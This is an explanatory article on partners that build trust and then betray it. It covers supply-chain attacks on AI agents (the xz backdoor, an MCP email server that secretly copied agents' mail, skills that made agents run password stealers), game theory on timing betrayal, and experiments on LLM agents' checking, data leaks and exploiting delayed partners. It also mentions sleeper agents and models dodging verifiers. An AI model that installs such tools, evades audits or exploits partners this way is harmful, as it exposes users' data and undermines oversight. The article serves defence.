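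Some of the earlier work may have been preparation for the backdoor. In June 2023, an account called Hans Jansen contributed a change that the backdoor later relied on. The account's only other trace online is its later promotion of the backdoored version. The change could have passed for an innocent attempt to make xz faster, so even a careful reviewer would have had little reason to reject it.

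### An email tool with a two-day record

The second case involved a tool for AI agents. Agents often connect to other software through programs called MCP servers, which use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had written an MCP server that let agents send messages. In September 2025, a developer copied it and published the copy as postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

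According to the security company Koi, the copy worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled, while the agents saw only that their messages had been sent. These emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

This tool had hardly any history, although Koi wrote that such a tool can be legitimate "for months". The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. Its 1,643 total downloads fit those dates, since they amount to about eight days at Koi's estimate of 1,500 a week.

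Most of the trust therefore came from Postmark's name, the working code and the developer's account. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) describes the account, which had 31 other packages, as looking established and genuine. Postmark said it had no involvement and had not previously published its tool on npm. An agent that counted fifteen working versions as a long record would have been misled, because a developer can publish fifteen versions in an afternoon.

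Koi's software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions. Koi published its finding on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, and OSV issued a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the next day. The developer deleted the package from npm, but copies already on users' machines would have kept forwarding email. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use.

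The malicious version came only two days after the upload, which suggests a plan from the start. Koi also wondered whether an honest developer had run into money trouble or accepted an offer, but that seems less likely.

### Clean copies that turned malicious in July 2026

A larger attack in 2026 used skills, which are bundles of instructions that an agent loads and follows. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copies appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July and were harmless at first. On 11 July, the attacker changed their setup instructions so that agents would download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August, and the platforms removed them within twelve hours of its report.

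The marketplace had counted 1.7 million installs by then. This figure includes repeat installs and combines several related skills, so the number of victims is unknown.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, a Python registry. Both were malicious from their first day, and defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills that started out clean lasted three weeks after they became malicious. This fits the idea that a clean start helps an attacker avoid detection, but the two platforms may also differ in how closely people watch them.

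Some malicious tools attack from the start. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes tools that posed as connections to cryptocurrency exchanges and launched malware before an agent had used them. A check before installation could catch such an attack, but the Paperclip copies would have passed one on 5 July.

### When it pays to cash in a reputation

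*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) offers an explanation for when such betrayals happen. A decision maker repeatedly consults an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, and can judge the adviser only by how reliable the advice has been. An enemy wants the decision maker to choose badly, but the decision maker soon discovers any lie, and the enemy then loses its influence. The enemy therefore tells the truth while the stakes are low and lies when they are high enough to justify losing that influence.

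Before the betrayal, the enemy's advice is as useful as a friend's and reveals little about which of the two is giving it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind, the enemy typically builds trust first and then destroys it by exploiting it.

An example simpler than Sobel's model shows how the stakes determine when a supplier betrays its users. Suppose a supplier earns 1 in each period that it serves its users honestly, and the relationship has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each period. Endless honest service is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The supplier can also betray its users once, earning B in that period and nothing afterwards. B depends on how much access the users have given the supplier's tool.

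If the supplier plans to betray its users in period T, it collects its honest income until then and exchanges the rest, worth 10 at that point, for B. At the start, the plan is worth

10 + 0.9^(T−1) × (B − 10).

Betrayal is worthwhile only if B is above 10. The supplier's best date depends on how the users expand the tool's access:

| What a betrayal would earn | Best time to betray |
|---|---|
| 5 in every period | Never |
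| 1 in period 1, rising by 1 each period to a limit of 8 | Never |
| 1 in period 1, rising by 1 each period to a limit of 15 | Period 15 |
| 3 in period 1, rising by 3 each period to a limit of 15 | Period 5 |
| 3 until a promotion in period 30 raises it to 15 | Period 30 |

These cases differ only in the supplier's access. The supplier's character is the same in all of them, and none of the relationships has an end date. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, reach a similar result for partners who choose whether to stay or quit while the stakes vary at random. The weaker type of partner chooses based only on the current stakes and the lowest past stakes, not on how long the relationship has lasted.

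A supplier that could already profit from betrayal may still wait for more access. If betrayal would earn it 30 now or 40 in the next period, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37, where 1 is the payoff from cooperating now and 0.9 is the weight on the next period's payoff. Jia Tan could add code directly to XZ Utils for almost fourteen months before inserting the backdoor. Some of that time was probably spent on preparation, but good behaviour by someone who already has valuable access does not prove good intentions.

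A supplier may betray its users sooner if it might lose access. Suppose the opportunity to earn 40 has a 50% chance of disappearing before the next period, leaving only honest service worth 10. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10) = 23.5, so the supplier betrays its users now for 30.

A planned change to systemd, the Linux component that linked remote logins to xz, may also have hurried Jia Tan. In late January 2024, systemd's developers mentioned plans to remove that link. This would have defeated the attack, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that it sped up the attacker's schedule. The formal proposal came on 29 February, six days after the backdoor was added, so only the January mentions could have influenced when it was first added. There is no direct evidence that the attacker had seen them.

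The limit of 10 in the example depends on what honest service earns. At 2 per period, the supplier would have 20 to lose and users could safely give it twice as much access. Free tools such as xz and postmark-mcp bring their suppliers little or no income, so a hostile supplier gives up almost nothing by betraying their users. (A deposit also raises the limit, as a later section explains.)

### Limits that do not loosen with time

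An AI agent that installs tools and updates unattended should treat approval as applying only to the version approved. On 17 September, the agents that used postmark-mcp were running different code from what their owners had accepted, although the tool's name and developer were the same.

A tool's access should not grow automatically with its record of good behavior. If it does, a hostile supplier only has to behave well until the access is worth more than the income it could still earn honestly. Users can prevent this by keeping the access small, even when they can't tell which suppliers are hostile.

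Suppose the buyer's agent in the one-year contract sends its orders through a free email tool and needs to write to thirty known suppliers. A filter outside the tool could allow messages to those thirty addresses and block all others. It would have stopped the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent, even if no one had noticed the new version. The filter would also delay the first message to a new supplier until someone added the address.

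After a year of using a tool to deliver email, a company may want it to handle payments too. Reliable email delivery is weak evidence of what the supplier would do with access to money, so the company should make that decision as if the tool were new.

Companies will mostly have to set such limits themselves. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision of MCP moves security enforcement from the protocol to the companies and developers who use it.

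### Defences in use and what they cost

Pinning, the most common precaution against bad updates, means telling the installer to use one exact version of a tool. An agent pinned to version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would not have run version 1.0.16. But most tools rely on many other packages, and pinning the tool does not necessarily pin those.

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test at the security company Corelight in which one pinned tool ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, while the tool's version number stayed the same. Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would keep fetching packages from a public registry. The servers on one administrator's workstation had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a single bad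 package could have done serious damage.

Corelight then froze five tools completely, using a fixed list of every package. Over the next two weeks it started them 457 times, and the packages never changed. But frozen code also misses repairs. When Corelight froze one tool, 40 of its packages were already out of date, including some that mattered for security. Someone still has to check regularly for known flaws, and James Lagermann, who ran the tests, does this every night for the tools he maintains.

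Agents can make the problem worse by choosing old software. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned tools they know from their training data, and that serious flaws in these tools remain unfixed.

A valid signature shows that a release came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't protect users when the key holder is the attacker. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund's report, pointed out that the xz attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could have altered older releases too. Debian first went back to version 5.4.5, which came out after Jia Tan had taken over publishing releases.

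GitHub announced two-factor authentication and verified publishers for npm after a series of attacks in September 2025. These measures make it harder to steal an honest developer's account, but as Semgrep notes, they don't stop people from trusting the wrong package.

Users can also build a program from its public source instead of installing the packaged release. Arch Linux switched to this method for xz on the day of Freund's private report. Building from the public source would have left out the part that activated the backdoor, though it would still have included the rest of the hidden code. This method takes more work, and it won't protect users if a future attacker puts the whole backdoor in the public source.

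Reviewing software again after every change addresses betrayal more directly, but few marketplaces seem to do it. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 public MCP servers. Even a marketplace that scans a skill on arrival can miss later changes. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test in which the security firm AIR changed the online instructions behind an approved skill and, by its own count, reached about 26,000 agents.

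Reading every change would be expensive. The Corelight tool alone had 23 changed packages in five weeks, or more than four a week, and a company may use dozens of such tools. A cheaper review looks only for changes in what a tool does, such as contacting a new address, which is roughly how Koi caught postmark-mcp. (How much checking a reliable partner still needs is the subject of the next section.)

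Users can also find such changes by running the tool in a closed test environment. Zenity (2026) offers a free service that gives a skill fake passwords and records what it does with them. The company developed it to identify malicious skills and found dozens, including one with more than 250,000 installs that had gone undetected for several months. A tool that has not yet turned malicious will pass, so users need to repeat the test after each change. A tool may also behave differently when it is being observed. Freund found that the xz backdoor stayed inactive under some of the programs analysts use to examine software.

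A company can also wait before installing updates, hoping others will find any problem first. A two-week delay would have protected existing users of postmark-mcp, because its theft became public after eight days. It would not have been long enough for the Paperclip skills, which went unnoticed for 21 days, or for xz. The delay leaves known flaws open for two more weeks, and it stops working if everyone waits. Companies could make an exception for urgent repairs, but attackers can exploit that exception. In March 2024, Jia Tan published a supposed fix for errors that the backdoor had caused.

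## How much to keep checking a reliable partner

A partner that is planning a late betrayal gains most when tests and inspections stop. But these checks cost money and can look wasteful after a long run of good results. An agent therefore has to decide how far to relax them, and it should consider more than the partner's good record.

### Paying a coin to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how much language models check a teammate when checking is expensive. Four agents have to escape from a room by submitting a password made up of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent knows one answer. For the other three, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or submit a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and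 a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, one agent dies at random. Survivors keep their remaining coins.

Three of the agents were copies of the same model. The fourth, called D, was a program that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Nobody announced D's errors, so the others had to infer them from conflicting answers or from the death of an agent that had submitted a wrong password.

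Some models check a lot whoever their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If the model with memory checked a reliable D's team less than the version without memory did, Chen counted the difference as trust. The table shows the average total number of checks the three copies made per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
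|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut it by less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that fall is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

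The models resumed much of their checking after failures. After a single error in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as often over the next ten games as it did without any memory, but Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a perfect partner. When D was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus 4.6 made 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33, and Sonnet 4.6 made 2.87 instead of 2.20.

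The models also differed in whom they checked. After one early error, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, compared with 3%. The two Claude models kept checking the whole team and aimed about a quarter of their checks at D, but after two errors in a row they too aimed more than half at D.

The models were more suspicious of a partner after two consecutive errors than after two errors far apart. Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at partner D after errors in games 1 and 2, but only 24% after errors in games 1 and 5. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same whether the errors were consecutive or far apart. Chen suggests that the models carry a short summary of each partner from game to game, and that two consecutive errors are easier to summarize as unreliability. If so, a hostile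 partner could attract less suspicion by spacing out its betrayals.

GPT-5.1 scored highest under all six of D's schedules and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest. In the games where D sometimes failed, 84% of the GPT-5.1 agents survived, compared with 44% of the Flash agents. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody had submitted a password. By implication, wrong passwords killed about 5% of the GPT-5.1 agents and 0.6% of the Flash agents. Flash's caution prevented mistakes, but far more of its agents died from indecision than would have died from mistakes.

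GPT-5.4 mini did well without learning to trust. It checked little from the start, so it scored higher than either Claude model when D was reliable. With only six models and one game, it is hard to tell whether distrust of its teammates was the reason Flash failed to decide.

The main limitation of these results for late betrayal is that D's errors came on a schedule, whether or not anyone was checking. With a reliable D, the three GPT-5.1 agents together checked D's answer only about once in 17 games. A partner that waited until checks were this rare to give a wrong answer would very probably have succeeded, and GPT-5.1's high scores are no evidence that its level of checking would be safe against such a partner.

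### Trust and leaked information

Agents that trust a partner may also tell it more than they should. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave one agent confidential data and had another ask it for help with a task. For example, a project manager's agent might need a team's total salary cost but not individual salaries. They set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high, and counted how often it disclosed more than the task required. They ran 1,488 conversations across all settings. The table shows the results under one of the three software frameworks they used.

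| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this increase was built into the experiment, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent guarded data and how much detail it gave. Xu and colleagues also report that the agents completed more tasks when trust was higher. But the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to its leak rates, so the claim may come from mixing up the two sets of figures.

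In tests at high trust, splitting each secret among several agents reduced Llama-3-8B's leak rate from 71% to 38% and DeepSeek's from 50% to 39%. Adding an agent to review messages before they went out instead reduced the rates to 36% and 40%. At low trust, splitting secrets made leaks somewhat more common, partly because the agents had to exchange more messages.

In the contract example, the buyer's agent may reasonably test fewer parts from a supplier with a good record. But it should not start telling the supplier about the buyer's finances or lack of other suppliers, because that information would help the supplier judge when the buyer could no longer respond to a betrayal.

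### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

chance of betrayal × loss from an undetected betrayal > cost of checking.

Suppose testing a part costs the buyer 1 and using a weak part costs 50. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance that the part is weak exceeds 1/50, or 2%.

The buyer can stop testing once the chance that the next delivery is bad falls below a threshold, which is 2% if a weak part would cost 50. Laplace proposed a simple estimate of that chance in the eighteenth century. After n good deliveries and no bad ones, it is 1/(n+2), as though the buyer had already seen one good and one bad delivery before the contract began. The estimate is 10% after eight good deliveries and drops below 2% after 49. If a weak part would cost 500, the threshold is 0.2%, and it takes 499 good deliveries to get below it, or more than nine years of weekly trade. With one bad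 delivery out of n, the estimate is 2/(n+2), so the buyer would need a record of 99 deliveries instead of 49 to get below 2%.

Using an estimated fault rate to decide when to test works reasonably well for a supplier whose machines occasionally turn out a faulty part, because the chance of a fault is about the same each week. But a strategic supplier is unlikely to cheat while it has a lot of trade to lose, and becomes more likely to cheat near the end of the relationship or when an unusually large order makes cheating more profitable. A buyer that followed the estimate would test the first 49 deliveries of the year but not the last three, when the supplier has the least to lose.

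In the first section's example, a supplier with a clean record still had a 70% chance of being strategic and cheating in week 52. After 51 good deliveries, the simple estimate of that chance is 1/53, or 1.9%. The expected loss from skipping the last test then seems to be 0.94, slightly less than the test would cost, but it is actually 35. Sobel's hostile adviser exploits the same error when the stakes rise.

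The buyer would do better to ask separately how likely the supplier is to be strategic and whether a strategic supplier would gain by cheating this week. If it would gain, testing is worthwhile even if the chance that the supplier is strategic is only 3%.

### Partners that cooperate first and defect later

Some methods for tracking trust respond to a failure much faster than Laplace's estimate. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes one that keeps running counts of good results and failures. Before each update, it multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, and it gives failures extra weight. Trust is the share of good results in the total. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an unbroken record never counts for more than ten good results, however long it is. If a failure has a weight of 3, the first one after a long unbroken record changes the counts to 9 and 3, and trust falls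 from 100% to 75%. By Laplace's estimate, one bad delivery after 51 good ones would raise the estimated chance of another bad one to only 3.7%.

*DynaTrust* (2026) uses a similar method against sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them to attack. Trust rises slowly and collapses after one clearly malicious act, so the attacker struggles to regain its influence. But neither method lowers trust before the first betrayal.

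*In Trust We Survive*, by Chen, Barbero and colleagues at Leiden University (2026), introduces Emergent Trust Learning, in which an agent keeps a trust level between −1 and 1. This level rises after good outcomes, falls after bad ones, and is drawn towards its own long-run average. The agent played 500-round matches, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against simple programs, including one that cooperated at first and then switched to defection. Against partners that exploited it, the agent lost some rounds and then gradually stopped cooperating. It had a higher overall success rate than tit-for-tat or any of the other programs.

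That success rate is a poor measure of protection from betrayal. A match counted as a success if the player averaged more than 2.5 points per round, which nobody can do against a constant defector. Even a player who cooperated until the partner turned, and defected from exactly that round on, would exceed 2.5 only if the partner had cooperated for more than 375 of the 500 rounds. The matches were also long enough for a player to respond gradually, because losing a few points in 500 rounds matters little. But a buyer that loses 50 on the last delivery has no later deliveries in which to use what it has learned.

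### Slow retaliation

How quickly an agent responds also affects whether its partner defects. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Each agent could change its choice every second, but the change took effect and became visible to its partner only after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own reward, with no mention of exploiting the delay.

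Both models cooperated most when there was no delay. With delays of 5 or 10 seconds, one agent exploited the other much more often. In one match with a 5-second delay, an agent wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and defected again. The partner may not have seen the first defection yet.

Cooperation partly recovered with delays of 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to slow retaliation rarely setting off a long chain of further defections. The short matches may also have contributed. The researchers measured only the last 20 seconds, and with a 20-second delay, the choices taking effect then had been made between seconds 20 and 40, which left time for one exchange of retaliation at most. They ran ten matches per delay, all between agents with the same very agreeable personality, so the exact relationship between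 delay and cooperation is uncertain. The finding that moderate delay encourages defection is easier to believe, because people respond in the same way and the theory predicts it.

The theory is a small extension of the continuation-probability condition. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an unforgiving partner needs d rounds to respond to a defection. The defector then gets 5 points instead of 3 for d rounds, and 1 instead of 3 afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

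δ^d ≥ 1/2.

If the partner responds after one round, the chance of another round has to be at least 50%, as before. If it takes four rounds, the chance has to be at least 84%, and if it takes ten, 93%. A buyer that stores its parts and tests them once a month is therefore less able to deter its supplier from cheating than one that tests each week, even if both test the same number of parts. It also cannot respond to anything the supplier does in the last few weeks of the contract.

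### Fixed, random and stake-dependent checks

An agent that lacks the resources to check everything has to choose when to check. It can check on fixed dates, at random, or more often when the partner has more to gain from betrayal.

A field experiment in Chile shows that people can evade checks made on a fixed schedule. The government bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, arranged for inspectors to visit some groups of street markets on a regular weekly schedule and others on days that varied. Undercover shoppers then tried to buy the fish. Compared with markets that had no inspections, unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19.2 percentage points, while predictable visits reduced it by 6.0 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Sellers learned the schedule and moved their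 illegal sales to other days and places.

The sellers also learned how the inspectors worked. Some hid the fish behind the stall, and others put it on ice and said they had frozen it before the ban. Frequent visits seemed to reduce sales less than infrequent ones (by 7.0 points, compared with 16.2), perhaps because frequent visits gave sellers more chances to learn. That difference could be due to chance, but an agent would still be wise to vary both what it tests and when.

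Random checks can deter a calculating partner with surprisingly few tests. Suppose that a weak part saves the supplier G if nobody tests it. If the buyer does test it, the supplier has to replace it, saves nothing, and loses future trade worth F. Cheating does not pay if the chance of a test is at least

G / (G + F).

Suppose that in the one-year contract, a weak part saves the supplier 2 and each remaining week of trade is worth 2 to it. With k weeks left after the current one, the chance of a test has to be at least 1/(k+1). This minimum is 2% in the first week, 9% in week 42, 50% in week 51 and 100% in week 52. Testing at these rates takes an average of only four and a half tests over the year, about three of them in the last ten weeks. The table compares this plan with two others that use about as many tests.

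| Testing plan | Weeks in which the supplier gains by cheating |
|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks, on known dates | 48 |
| At random, with an 8.7% chance each week | The last 11 |
| At random, with a chance that rises to 100% in week 52 | None |

The buyer can announce the third plan openly, since the supplier gains nothing by knowing the odds. But the plan deters only deliberate cheating. Fear of a test won't improve parts made on faulty machines, so the buyer also needs enough early tests to find out how good the parts are.

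The formula also implies that the buyer should test more when the stakes are higher or there are signs that the relationship may be ending. If an order in week 26 is ten times the usual size and weak parts would save the supplier 20, the chance of a test should be at least 28% instead of 4%. If the contract has no end date and the chance of another week is 0.9, testing 10% of deliveries is enough. If that chance falls to 0.4, for instance because the buyer has missed a renewal date, the buyer has to test at least 60% of deliveries.

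A buyer that decides each week whether a test seems worthwhile cannot achieve the same result. If the supplier were always honest, the buyer would save money by not testing, and then the supplier would gain by cheating. In the standard model, the supplier cheats just often enough to make a test worth its cost. If a test costs 1 and cheating costs the buyer 50, that is 2% of the time. A harsher penalty lets the buyer test less but does not make the supplier more honest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this paradox to the auditing of AI systems. A software agent can avoid the problem by fixing the odds of a test in advance and following the random draw even when a test seems pointless.

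There is some evidence that random checks work on language models. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an agent acting as a trader had to justify its proposals to another acting as a risk manager. When the risk manager checked only a few randomly chosen claims, the outcomes were about as safe as when it checked them all.

A partner can more easily evade checks that depend on the stakes if it supplies the information about what is at stake. For example, a supplier might describe a critical component as routine. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a model reports what influenced its answer and a verifier concentrates on the factors the model calls important, so the model can avoid scrutiny by playing a factor down. When the verifier spread 10% of its checks across all factors regardless of the report, in almost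 all cases honest reporting was better for the model than hiding everything. The buyer's agent could likewise keep a small part of its testing budget for deliveries that seem unimportant.

Even if the buyer is sure to test in week 52, the test deters the supplier only if it is reliable. By then the supplier has no future trade to lose, so testing can at most ensure that the supplier saves nothing by shipping a weak part. If the test misses one weak part in five, the supplier still expects to save 0.4 by shipping one. The supplier will be tempted to do this unless it has something else to lose, such as a deposit.

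## Markets that make a last betrayal costly

Checks do little to restrain a partner that is about to leave and has nothing at stake. Operators of illegal online markets have often been in that position. Their customers, who mostly buy drugs, can't sue a dishonest seller, so the operator usually holds each payment until the goods arrive. Several operators handled payments reliably for a year or more and then disappeared with the money, which users call an exit scam.

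The market Evolution opened in January 2014. In March 2015 its operators closed it and took bitcoin worth about $12 million, by press estimates at the time. Wall Street Market had run for nearly three years when, according to US prosecutors, its operators took about $11 million of their customers' money in April 2019. Many users were then moving to Wall Street Market from a larger rival that had recently announced it would close.

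Suppose an operator earns a 4% commission and holds two weeks' worth of sales at any time. The held money equals 50 weeks of commission, so an operator who expects the police to close the site sooner than that makes more by stealing the money and leaving first. An influx of customers increases the held money and the commission in the same proportion, but it may also attract the police and so shorten the time the operator expects the site to stay open.

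Trade recovers quickly after a dark web market closes. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) used Bitcoin records to study 24 unexpected closures, some by police and some by dishonest operators. Users soon moved to other markets, preferring the one with the most trade, but this did not punish operators who had already left.

### Why ratings fail when a seller is leaving

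A good rating is valuable to a seller because it brings in later sales. A seller who plans no later sales can cheat every current customer and lose nothing from the bad reviews. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call this the exit problem and consider it extremely hard to solve.

One simulation tested five published rating systems in a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a cheating strategy. Honest sellers kept a quarter of the price as profit, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept the full price. A cheat could therefore match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales. Buyers learned only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and they always reported it truthfully.

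The table gives the cheats' average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day simulation.

| Rating system | Cheats at random | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, opens new account | Always cheats, keeps opening new accounts | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own experience only | 122 | 139 | 5,573 | 146 |
| Beta Reputation System (shared reports) | 63 | 59 | 229 | 126 |
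| TRAVOS (own experience, then shared reports) | 58 | 74 | 310 | 225 |
| Own experience, then referrals | 82 | 270 | 263 | 200 |
| Basic Trunits (trust units) | 0 | 101 | 292 | 35 |

The strategy in the third column comes closest to a seller leaving for good, which Kerr and Cohen did not simulate. The seller builds a good record, cheats until the first complaints are due and then abandons the account. If the seller made the same steady sales as an honest one, this strategy would earn 75% more.

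Two of the systems seem to withstand sellers who cheat and then return under new accounts. Kerr and Cohen explain that by the second cycle, buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to the new accounts. But the cheating succeeded in the first cycle, and a seller who is really leaving needs only one cycle.

Basic Trunits works like a deposit. A seller needs a certain number of trust units for each sale, depending on its value. The market operator locks up these units until the buyer reports back, and a seller who cheats loses them. This drove out all the random cheats. But each new account came with free units, so a cheat could get a new deposit by opening another account. A deposit must also be something the seller would still want after leaving, and the units were useless outside the market.

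Two-thirds of the sellers in this market were dishonest and new accounts were free, so the profits in the table don't predict profits in a real market. On the other hand, Kerr and Cohen did not try to find the most profitable timing for the cheats, and real buyers don't always report truthfully.

Later work confirmed that some of these weaknesses are built into the rating formulas. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a cheat can exploit four trust models indefinitely by alternating between honesty and cheating at the right intervals. No single interval works forever against a fifth model, under which the cheat must cooperate more after each cycle to regain the same level of trust. This requirement does not penalize a cheat who leaves after the last betrayal.

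### What people do with a partner's record

People in laboratory markets also behave well while a reputation is useful and worse as the end approaches. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, studied a game in which one borrower could receive up to eight loans, one after another. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version. An ordinary borrower got 150 for keeping a loan, 60 for repaying it and 10 if the lender refused to lend. The lender got 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if the borrower didn't, and got 10 for refusing. The experimenters gave a third of the borrowers payoffs that made repaying the better choice.

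An ordinary borrower has no reason to repay the eighth loan, so the eighth lender should lend only if there is at least an 11/14 (79%) chance that the borrower prefers to repay. Each earlier lender's threshold is 11/14 of the next lender's, because ordinary borrowers also repay some loans to protect their reputation. The threshold is 30% for the fourth lender and 38% for the fifth. Since a third of borrowers preferred to repay, the theory predicts that ordinary borrowers will always repay the first three loans and sometimes default from the fourth on.

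Camerer and Weigelt found roughly the predicted pattern, but borrowers repaid more often and kept repaying for longer than predicted. This would make sense if lenders believed that another 17% of borrowers preferred to repay even when the payoffs favored default. If that means 17% of the ordinary borrowers, the share of reliable borrowers rises to about 45%, and the first defaults should come with the fifth loan.

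Schmidt extended the theory to lenders who think a default may be an accident. Because these lenders may forgive a default, a selfish borrower with a good enough record can default before the last round, on the seventh loan, and still expect to receive the eighth.

*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) compared ratings with lasting relationships. In the experiment, 144 students traded for 30 rounds and knew the number of rounds in advance. In each round, a buyer could keep 35 cents or send them to a seller. If the seller shipped the goods, both ended with 50 cents. If the seller didn't ship, the buyer ended with nothing and the seller with 70 cents. Buying was therefore worthwhile only if the seller shipped more than 70% of the time.

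Students bought 37% of the time when they met a new, unknown seller in every round, 56% when they could also see the seller's full shipping record, and 83% when the same two people traded throughout. Buyers with access to records earned an average of 40 cents from sellers who had shipped their last order, 17 from those who had not, and 31 from those with no record. Buying from a newcomer left a buyer 4 cents worse off on average than not buying, and only later buyers could use the information it produced. In a fixed pair, the buyer benefited from that information.

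Trade collapsed in the last two rounds both with ratings and in fixed pairs. The students alternated between buying and selling, so for many, round 29 was the last chance to sell. Some sellers still shipped at the end, when they had nothing to gain from it.

Cheating also harmed honest sellers. Buyers considering a seller who had shipped the previous order bought about 67% of the time if their own previous seller had treated them well, but 58% of the time if that seller had cheated them. A seller who cheats and leaves therefore makes customers warier of other sellers.

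A record can also make cooperation easier by showing how long a partner usually behaves well. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) had 264 students play five ten-round matches and then five more with new partners. One player moved first in each round and the other responded. In the second set of matches, some first movers saw everything their new partner had done in the first set. The partners had not known anyone would see this, so they had no reason to change their play to impress later partners.

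First movers cooperated 60.9% of the time when they saw records of a partner's past selfishness and 53.4% when they did not. The difference was only marginally significant, so it is safer to conclude that the records did not reduce cooperation overall than that they increased it. If people cooperated only because a partner might be sincere, those records should have ended their cooperation.

Good records raised trust, and bad ones did not lower it on average. But first movers who had been trusting became much less willing to start by cooperating with partners with bad records, while those who had rarely trusted anyone cooperated slightly more even with these partners, perhaps because they had expected worse.

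The trusting players also used records to defect before their partners did. Against partners who had typically cooperated for a while and then defected, they defected first in 68% of matches if they had seen the record and in 42% if they had not. Neither side cooperated significantly more in round 10 than before. In the contract example, the buyer's agent can use a record of how the supplier's earlier contracts ended to decide how long to trust the supplier, but the record won't make the last delivery safe.

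Cox and colleagues also point out that when later experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs in the lending game, behaviour moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. The theory describes the general decline better than it predicts the effect of a new rule.

### Deposits

A deposit works in the last round because its owner wants it back whether or not there is any future trade. It deters betrayal if

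chance that the betrayal is proved × deposit > gain from betrayal.

If the supplier would gain 200 by cheating on the last delivery and the buyer could prove it 80% of the time, the deposit must exceed 200/0.8 = 250. This assumes the supplier keeps the gain even when the buyer proves the betrayal. If the supplier must also pay for the damage, it keeps the 200 only in the 20% of cases without proof, an expected gain of 40, so a deposit above 50 is enough.

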